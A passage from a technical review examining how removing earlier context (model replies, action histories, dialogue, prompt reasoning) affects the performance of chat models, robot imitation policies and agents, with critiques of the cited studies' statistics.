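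The remaining messages, almost two-thirds, depended on something earlier. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, counted such dependence differently, by searching 7,463 public conversations for phrases that signal requirements such as a budget, a location or a deadline. In 44.8% of the conversations, the user had mentioned at least one type of requirement earlier and left it out of the last message. Tannenbaum didn't run any models, so this doesn't show how many answers would have changed, and some of those requirements may no longer have mattered. The two findings are compatible, because the requirements Tannenbaum counted are in the user's messages, while most of the savings in the chat experiment came from cutting the model's replies.

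Predicting which messages need the earlier replies is hard. The researchers trained a classifier to decide, for each message, whether to include GPT-5.2's past replies in its context. Its F1 for predicting which version the judge would prefer was only 0.61. When used cautiously, the classifier kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens, a much smaller reduction than the summaries gave.

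### Replaying a conversation without the replies

A researcher can isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies by replaying a finished conversation. The researcher replaces those replies, leaves the user's messages unchanged, and has the model write its final answer again. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* applied this method to split instructions like Jay's, replacing every reply before the last with the single word "Acknowledged." It tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

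Removing the replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.041. The effect varied widely by task and model. When the task was writing commands for other software, removing the replies raised scores by 0.223, and all five models improved. In programming it lowered scores by 0.133, perhaps because an earlier draft of the code is a useful starting point. Across tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models improved.

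The effects also differed between conversations. On tasks with a right-or-wrong score, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About a quarter of the results changed, but accuracy rose by less than six points. Some of these results would have changed in a simple rerun. Such chance changes should roughly cancel over all conversations, so they distort the two counts more than the average gain.

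Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the input, which can itself help a model, so the researchers repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations chosen before they had seen any results for this condition, the short placeholder raised the score by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. Shortening is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, though the interval for the difference (−0.039 to 0.035) does not rule out a moderate effect of length. The control also matches the number of words, not tokens, and a page of "Acknowledged." is unusual input for a model.

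*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* uses more natural filler in a related test. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and flagged 104 for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. In a similar case, a user asked for code that used one plotting method and later asked for a different method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old one. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced all earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or computer code of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the same check found no carried-over errors.

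This result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the categories describe errors that come from an earlier reply, and a model can't copy a setting from a reply it hasn't seen. The researchers also started from flagged cases, and an unchanged rerun might have removed some of the flags. The test does show that a long input alone doesn't reproduce these errors, but the new answers may not have been better. The filler also wasn't entirely neutral. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

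*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found a more consistent benefit in questions about videos. Deleting the earlier replies raised the accuracy of all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Deletion shifts the positions of the remaining text, so the researchers also hid the replies from five of the models while keeping every position fixed. Removing or hiding the replies recovered only part of the accuracy lost by splitting the question into turns, so the split itself probably does some harm.

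### Replies that add no information but change the answer

In Jay's problem, the user supplies every fact needed for the answer. The model derived "three hours" from those facts, so its reply adds no Shannon information about the correct answer. An ideal reader could ignore the reply, but a real model may keep "three hours" and fail to recalculate when the user mentions the melting. *The Cost of Conversation* reports that wrong earlier replies biased later answers in this way. A reply stating that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60 would also add no information, but it would make the right answer easier to reach by leaving less to calculate later.

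Models also differ in whether they rely more on the user's statements in a chat or on their own. Pan, Fan and colleagues tested 52 models for this in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*. The commercial models favoured the user's statements to varying degrees, and open-weight models trained to follow instructions clearly favoured them. A model that favours its own statements would probably be more affected by its early mistakes than one that favours the user's, even with the same facts in context.

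Whether a reply counts as necessary therefore depends on the score. Removing replies from the replayed conversations often changed the result, so by that measure they were often necessary. But the model needed them to answer correctly in only some conversations, and in others they were harmful. A study that reports only how often the answer changed would not distinguish these two groups.

None of this applies when a reply contains something the user never provided, such as a search result or the list of citations. The model then needs the reply for its facts, as an ideal reader would.

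### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing every reply doesn't show which one caused the problem, so *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* includes a second experiment. The researchers replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged." and had the model regenerate all its later replies. They left everything before the replaced reply, and the user's later messages, unchanged.

They chose conversations in which the model did worse with the split instruction than with the complete one. On tasks scored right or wrong, this meant it solved the complete instruction and failed the split one. On the other two tasks, its score fell by at least 0.10. From 977 such conversations, they selected 237 and made 1,440 usable edits, about six in each. At least one edit improved the score in 151 conversations (63.7%). Among the 157 conversations scored right or wrong, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4%.

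The experiment would have produced some improvements even if the edits had no effect, so the improvements alone don't establish that a single bad reply ruined most of these conversations.

One reason is that only failures were selected. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of split instruction half the time. If a researcher runs 100 conversations and then reruns the 50 failures without changing anything, about 25 will succeed. Accuracy on the selected conversations rises from 0 to about 50% by chance alone, because they started at zero and any change in their results could only be an improvement.

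Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues ran the same split instructions repeatedly at that setting and found a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* took 60 edits that had produced large effects and ran each twice more. For 17 of the 60, whether the edit helped, hurt or did nothing varied across the three runs.

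The number of attempts matters too. If an edit has no effect, but each rerun has a probability p of improving the score by chance, the probability that at least one of six independent reruns improves it is

1 − (1 − p)⁶

With p = 0.10, this is 47%. With p = 0.155, it is 64%, which matches the reported share of conversations with a helpful edit. So a modest amount of luck in each rerun could produce that share even if the edits had no effect.

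In an average conversation, 31.5% of the edits improved the score, twice the rate in that calculation. If each edit had independently had a 31.5% chance of improving the score, about 90% of the conversations would have contained at least one improvement. The actual figure was lower because the improvements clustered in certain conversations. Those conversations may have contained several harmful replies, or the model may have been close to succeeding in them anyway.

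### What unedited reruns show

The best way to measure the role of luck is to rerun the conversations without the edit, which the researchers did for 40 of the failed conversations with Qwen3-14B. For each reply they had edited, they started two new runs from that point. They replaced the reply with "Acknowledged." in one run and kept the original in the other, and the model rewrote all its later replies in both. Both runs had the same chance of a lucky recovery, so any average difference between them comes from the edit.

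Over 219 such pairs, the edited run scored better in 57, the same in 127 and worse in 35. The average gain was 0.085 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154), so editing a reply helped on average, beyond the effect of running the conversation again. In the larger set of 237 conversations, the average gain over the original recorded score was 0.148. Some of that gain was probably luck, but the two sets differ, so we can't find out how much by subtracting 0.085 from 0.148.

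The right baseline for the 63.7% is the share of conversations in which at least one unedited rerun improved on the original score, with as many reruns as there were edits. The control doesn't provide this share, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* doesn't report it. A share of 20% would mean that the edits were responsible for most of the rescued conversations, while 55% would mean that they added little. Another safeguard is to choose the most helpful edit from one set of runs and measure its effect in a new set, since an edit that did well by chance is unlikely to do so again.

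The researchers also ran the whole-history version of the test on the same 40 conversations. The model regenerated only its final answer, either with the original history or with every earlier reply replaced. Compared with rerunning with the original history, replacing the replies raised the score by 0.358 with the short placeholder and 0.367 with the long one, so luck in the final answer doesn't explain the gains.

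They are also more than ten times the 0.027 gain over all conversations. The 40 conversations had already gone wrong, so their histories probably contained many misleading replies. In conversations that had gone well, the replies were more often useful, and removing them sometimes turned a success into a failure. The 0.027 gain is therefore the relevant figure for an engineer deciding whether to delete old replies from every conversation, though the larger figures would be relevant to a system that could tell when a conversation had gone wrong.

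Replacing one reply had a much smaller effect than replacing them all, perhaps because the same mistake often appears in several replies. If the model answers "three hours" twice before it learns about the melting, editing only the second answer leaves the first in place. The unedited run is also a stronger baseline in the one-reply experiment, because the model rewrites its later replies and may correct itself.

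The number of user messages between the edited reply and the final request had almost no correlation with the change in score (−0.005). Deleting the oldest replies first saves space, but this result suggests it isn't a good way to remove the harmful ones.

### A user who can't react

Replay keeps the user's messages fixed, even though some of them answered replies that the researcher has removed. Suppose Ana's robot asks, "Do you mean the blue crate?" and she answers, "Yes, that one." If the researcher replaces the question with "Acknowledged," her answer no longer identifies a crate. The model then fails, which makes its question look necessary. In a live conversation, Ana might have responded to "Acknowledged" by naming the crate herself.

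The bias can also go the other way. If the robot says it will fetch the green crate, Ana replies, "No, the glasses are in the blue one." Removing the robot's mistake looks harmless, or even helpful, partly because her reply stays in the record and gives the model a fact she might never have mentioned without the mistake.

Split instructions limit this problem, because the simulated user eventually reveals every fact. They don't eliminate it, since that user also chooses and words each fact in response to what the model just wrote. The researchers state that their estimates apply only to the recorded messages and exclude any effect through the user's later behaviour. To include that effect, they would have to let a real or simulated user respond to the edited reply. The two conversations would then diverge, and separating the effect of the edit from chance would take more runs.

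Keeping the user's messages fixed is sometimes the right test, however. When a chat service removes old replies from the model's input to save money, the user still sees them on the screen. Ana has read the model's question and answers it normally, but the question is no longer in the model's input when it responds to her. Replaying her recorded messages without the old replies reproduces this situation for the model's next answer. After that answer, her reaction may differ from the record, so the replay no longer shows what she would have written.

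## Tests on plans and action sequences

A robot's actions affect what it sees next, much as a chat model's replies affect what the user says next. If the robot moves the wrong crate, everything it sees afterwards may change. The measured effect of withholding context therefore depends on whether the test lets the robot's actions change what it sees later.

Suppose the robot has to unpack a whole kitchen, which takes 20 commands. A researcher can test its model in three ways.

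With recorded history, the model receives a log of a person's work so far and predicts that person's next command. At step 12, the log contains the person's first 11 commands, even if the model would have predicted some of them incorrectly. The Minecraft scores come from tests of this kind.

The model can also write all 20 commands as a plan before the robot moves. An early mistake can then make later commands wrong, and the model has no chance to detect it.

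In a closed-loop run, the robot carries out each command and the model receives the result before producing the next one. Mistakes affect later steps, but the model may be able to correct them.

Suppose the researcher withholds Ana's remark that the glasses are in the blue crate. A model that has to plan in advance can only guess which crate to open. In a closed-loop run, the robot can open crates until it finds the glasses, so the remark saves time but isn't necessary. With recorded history, the result depends on the step. The remark is redundant if the person in the log has already opened the blue crate, because the log then contains the answer.

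### Small losses over many steps

Suppose a model gets each command right 99% of the time with the full context and 97% of the time without some earlier remark. If a single wrong command ruins the job, and errors are independent, then

chance of finishing the job = (accuracy per command)ⁿ

where n is the number of commands.

| Commands in the job | With the remark | Without it | Difference in points |
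|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 54.4% | 27.4 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21.8% | 38.7 |

On recorded history, the remark looks almost useless. Over a job of 50 commands, withholding it costs nearly two-thirds of the successes.

The formula suits a plan that the robot carries out without checking the results. In a closed-loop run, the robot might notice and repair four out of five mistakes. With the remark, 0.2% of commands would then ruin the job, compared with 0.6% without it. Over 20 commands, the robot would finish 96.1% of jobs with the remark and 88.7% without it, so the difference shrinks to 7.4 percentage points.

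A closed-loop run can also go worse than the formula predicts. After a mistake, the model may face a situation that is missing from its training logs because the people who made the logs rarely got into it. A second mistake is then more likely than the first was. Finding out which of these effects is stronger requires running the task, because accuracy on recorded history doesn't measure it.

An agent's recovery from an ablation often depends on being able to look up the missing information again. Observation masking replaces old tool output in a software agent's context, such as the contents of a file, with a short placeholder, but keeps the record of the agent's actions. An agent that needs the file can reopen it. Suppose an agent fixes 60 of 100 bugs with or without masking, but takes an average of 46 steps with masking and 40 without. The old output wasn't necessary for success, though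 it saved six steps. If the researcher had stopped every run at 40 steps, masking would have lowered the success rate and the output would have looked necessary. A closed-loop ablation is therefore hard to interpret without the step limit and the number of steps taken.

Some information can't be recovered from later observations. In one simulated task from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon becomes invisible once it is in the bowl, so the robot can't count them by looking again.

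### Copying the last action

In logs of human behavior, each action is usually the same as the one before it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every action correctly except the first one after the light changes. If the same model controlled the car, it would never set off, because its previous action would always be to brake.

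If the log has 100 moments, this model is 99% accurate. A model that sees only the current picture and misreads the light 3% of the time is 97% accurate, but it can drive. A withholding test on the log would show that the history improves accuracy, but in this case the history helps only while someone else is driving.

Wen and colleagues argue that models copy the previous action when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action is easy to recover from the input. They trained models to imitate experts on six simulated robot tasks, with the current and previous observations as input. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the imitator's. The imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's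 on all six tasks, and imitators tended to perform worse when this gap was larger. Some imitators of a running "cheetah" never started to move.

Inputs other than past actions can also mislead a model. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a driving model that sees the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the indicator is on, although the indicator is an effect of braking. The same kind of model trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

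They also made such a cue on purpose by printing the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. In Pong, the model with the number predicted held-out expert moves better than the model without it, but it played worse.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier driving experiment by other researchers that shows the same reversal without a planted cue. It compares two models with the same architecture in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received the car's past positions.

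| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratios mean little. But the first row alone suggests that the past positions help, while the other three suggest that they do harm. The model with the history failed only when its own actions determined what came next. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because that model also predicted recordings from outside its training data better than the model without the history.

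Newer robot models can have the opposite fault, where their actions depend too little on the previous ones. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models that generate movements by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps, in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. These models' actions were much harder to predict from the previous action than the human demonstrators' actions were. On the same tasks, an older type of model that outputs a single best estimate was more predictable than the demonstrators. Training the diffusion models to predict their past actions along with their future ones made them about as predictable as the demonstrators and roughly tripled the success rate of models with long histories.

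So history hurt the models in the older driving experiments partly because of how they learned, and those results don't show that robots generally do better without history.

### Robots that need to remember

Sobol Mark and colleagues gave a real two-armed robot four tasks that it can't do reliably from the current view alone. It has to search drawers for a key, put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and press a button, swap the right mug at a coffee machine, and take apart a puzzle and rebuild it in the original order. They trained separate models with different inputs or training objectives.

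| Success rate by input | Average | Drawers | Marshmallows | Mugs | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | 14.4% | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| With raw history | 12.8% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Raw history, trained to predict past actions | 31.8% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| With key frames | 53.6% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% |

The models in the first two rows failed in different ways, although their averages differ by less than two points, which alone would suggest that the history is unnecessary. Without history, the robot would press the button after one handful or repeatedly open and close the same drawer. With raw history, it sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

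Key frames are a few past images in which something important happened, such as the opening of a drawer. They come from the raw history, so they contain no extra information about the run, yet success was four times as high with them. This is most likely because runs differ in many irrelevant details, so a small set of demonstrations covers few of the possible histories. When runs are reduced to a few events, most resemble ones in the demonstrations. However, selecting key frames required outside help, since the researchers wrote criteria for important events in each task and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, picked out the frames. On the mug task, the model with raw history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, so the earlier tie came from too little training data.

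Torne and colleagues' method of predicting past actions helped a lot with the puzzle and the mugs but not at all with the drawers. Sobol Mark and colleagues point out that the arm pulls away from a drawer the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed. A model can therefore reconstruct its past movements perfectly without representing which drawers it has searched.

In one simulated task, the robot enters a seven-digit password by pressing buttons. To choose the next button, it needs to know how many it has already pressed. The researchers added a training objective that rewarded the model for predicting that number. Its count became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, so anyone who checked only the recordings would have kept the change. But on the robot's own runs, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

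The length of the plan matters too. Models like these usually output a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out some or all of it before looking again. In the password task, training the model to predict 10 movements at a time instead of 50 badly hurt the version with raw history but had little effect on a version that received the number of presses directly. Longer plans discourage the model from copying its last movement, possibly because that movement is a good guess for the next instant but a poor one for the next 50 movements.

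*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler version of the problem. A simulated agent has to end up on the left or the right, but it sees which side only once, at a random moment. That observation is necessary by construction, and an agent with the full history always has it. Success still fell as the runs got longer, and extra demonstrations eventually seemed to stop helping. Withholding the history on the longest runs would therefore have reduced success only slightly, even though no agent can beat chance without that observation.

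In *ActMem*, Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of history. Their robot model receives frames from up to about two minutes of video from the current run. They trained versions with less video and tested each in ten closed-loop runs on each of 26 simulated tasks.

| Video of the run so far | Tasks completed | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 126 seconds | 52.3% | 68.5% |
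| Last 10 seconds | 31.2% | 47.7% |
| None | 17.7% | 34.6% |

This design avoids two earlier problems, because each model had trained on the kind of input it received in the test and had to continue from the results of its own actions. The drop from 136 completed runs to 46, out of 260, is too large to attribute to chance in the individual runs, although training each version a second time would make the size of the effect more certain. Errors also seem to have accumulated, since without past video the robot completed half as many stages but only a third as many whole tasks.

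The benchmark contains only jobs where the right action depends on something no longer in view, so the result shows little about how much history an ordinary household job requires. It does support the claim that the robot couldn't just look again. In one task, the robot pours wine into a mug twice. When the model's internal representations of the current image after the first pour were compared with those after the second, their average similarity was 0.99, where 1 means identical in direction. The representations it formed after processing the whole video had a similarity of 0.22, so the number of pours could be recovered from the video but barely from the current image.

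The benefit also depended on how the history reached the part of the model that generates movements. In the full version, that part receives a compact internal summary of the current stage of the task. When Dong and colleagues gave it the representations of the whole video instead, the success rate fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. A researcher who started from the weaker design would have measured a smaller benefit from the same two minutes of video.

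### Dialogue that guides actions

Some tests give a model a recorded dialogue but let it move freely. Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, collected 2,050 dialogues between pairs of people in simulated houses made from photographs. One person walks around looking for a room that contains a certain object, and can ask questions. The other sees the next few steps of the best route and answers. A model then starts where the first person stood after an exchange, takes the dialogue up to that point as input, and moves by itself. Because the dialogue is recorded, the model's mistakes affect where it goes next but not what the people said.

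Thomason and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of dialogue and measured how much closer each one got to the goal. These are the results in unfamiliar houses, with the best of three training methods.

| Text in the input | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Name of the object | 1.90 m |
| Object and last answer | 2.05 m |
| Object and last question and answer | 2.27 m |
| Object and all questions and answers | 2.35 m |

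Thomason and colleagues conclude that looking further back in the dialogue improves performance, because only the model with the whole dialogue did significantly better than the model with just the object's name. That comparison doesn't isolate the older exchanges, since the whole dialogue also includes the latest one. The direct comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by 8 centimetres. An appendix gives a p-value of 0.56 for this comparison, so a difference at least this large would occur more than half the time if the older exchanges had no effect.

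A large effect would have been surprising. Two of the researchers annotated 100 of the dialogues and found that only 3.5% contained an utterance that depended on an earlier exchange. Another 14% contained one that depended on where the person had already walked, as in "You were there briefly but left." The model didn't receive those earlier movements. It also navigated poorly compared with a program that took the shortest path to the end points used in training, which made 9.76 metres of progress. A better model might benefit more from the older dialogue.

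*Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,042 recorded customer service conversations in which trained workers talked and pressed buttons such as "verify identity" and "offer refund". Company rules determine the order, so the right button often depends on the ones before it. The researchers compared a model that had the earlier actions in its context with one that didn't.

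| Score, averaged over three training runs | With earlier actions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whether to act, reply or end the chat | 87.6% | 76.8% |
| Choosing the button and the type of detail to enter | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Filling in details such as an account number | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| Choosing the recorded reply from 100 candidates | 21.7% | 18.6% |
| Getting the remaining steps right in succession | 31.3% | 29.2% |

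The drop in the last row is only 2.1 points, against 10.8 in the first, even though errors should accumulate over a conversation. This is probably because the model picks the recorded reply only about a fifth of the time even with the earlier actions, as the fourth row shows, so a sequence usually fails at the first reply the model has to choose. Any help the earlier actions give on later steps then has little effect on the score. A small loss per step becomes a large loss over a whole task only if the model can otherwise get most of the steps right.

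Choosing the recorded reply is also a strict test, since many other replies would be acceptable. People who handled complete conversations reached 82.7% overall, so the conversations themselves are manageable.

### Reasoning text in an agent's prompt

Plans and thoughts are also context, and designers often assume agents need them. ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, has a language model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action. The prompt contains two worked examples with thoughts such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2), next I need to take it." Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, varied these examples to find out what makes the method work.

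The experiments used AlfWorld, a text game with six types of household task, such as putting an object somewhere, cleaning it or heating it. The agent explores by typing commands and reading the results, so these are closed-loop runs. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games for each version of the prompt, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
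|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Same, without naming objects or places | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Order of ideas in each thought reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions in place of guidance | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Thoughts with no relevant content | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
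| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, pointless repetition | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| One example of each of the six tasks | 32.0 | Too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of the two from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's success to the similarity between the examples and the task, not to the content of the thoughts or their place between actions. They describe the models as performing approximate retrieval instead of reasoning.

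The first half of this claim is well supported for the three GPT models. Empty thoughts did about as well as helpful ones, and moving all the thoughts to the start helped. But Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models under standard ReAct, seemed to need the content of the thoughts. With empty thoughts it won 18 of 60 games instead of 34, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's general conclusion leaves out this exception.

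The experiment also changes only the thoughts in the examples. The models could still write their own thoughts during the game, and Verma and colleagues didn't test whether those mattered. They report that for GPT-3.5 Instruct, the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time, which suggests that this model made poor use of its thoughts.

The last row is the main evidence for similarity. All four models nearly always failed when both examples came from another task. But an example from another task may also lack a command that the agent needs. For cleaning tasks, the replacement examples were about cooling, and a model that has never seen the cleaning command may not guess its exact form. The synonyms have a similar side effect, since a model that reads "cupboard" in the examples may type it in a game that accepts only "cabinet".

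A further experiment more strongly supports the view that the model was following the examples closely. GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere, but had to put two objects there, which takes the same commands twice. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Like all the results in the table, this one comes from a model from early 2024 or before, and current agents may not be as brittle.

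### Naming the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. Xu and Gao's audit of failure judges assumed that each run had such a step, because the benchmark's creators had inserted one. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked how often ordinary failures have such a step.

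They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. For every point in each failed run, they replayed the agent's actions up to that point and then applied the benchmark's list of correct actions. A step is decisive if the correct actions could still produce the right database before it but not after it.

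Only 66 (11.1%) of 596 failures by one agent model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a decisive step. In most of the other failures, the agent stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a human. The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely between settings.

| Benchmark | Agent model | Failures | With a decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
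| τ-bench, airline | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0.0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

The 11.1% is therefore not a general rate for agents, and it also depends on the definition. For the coding agent, the share was 7.6% when Naagarajan and Streif applied the reference repair at each point and required the software's tests to pass. It rose to 52.4% when they required only that the repair could still be applied to the code.

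Suppose Ana's robot drops the crate and breaks the glasses. No later command can put them on the shelf, so dropping the crate was decisive. Now suppose the robot instead opens the blue crate, announces that a person will take over, and stops. It could still have finished the job at every point, so none of its steps made failure unavoidable. It failed because of what it left out, so searching the recorded steps for the one that was necessary for the failure would turn up nothing.

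Such runs still need a label in benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif follow the convention of marking where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. On one set of failures in the shop setting, a rule that always names the last step matches 96% of the labels. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule based only on position was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. A judge may therefore be accurate at naming the failing step only because it has picked up where the labels tend to be.

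The replay shows that a verified decisive step was enough to block the benchmark's own solution, but not that the step was necessary for the failure in Pearl's sense. Without that step, the agent might still have failed, for example by booking the right flight and then making another mistake. The replay also doesn't rule out another route to success after the step, such as cancelling the booking and starting again. Testing for necessity would require rerunning the agent from that step with and without the edit, as with single replies in a conversation.

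That experiment may implicate more than one step. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs in which people marked the errors, 81% of the runs contain more than one marked error, and the average is four. A run might still fail after any single error is corrected, and then none of the errors would count as necessary in a test that edits one step at a time.
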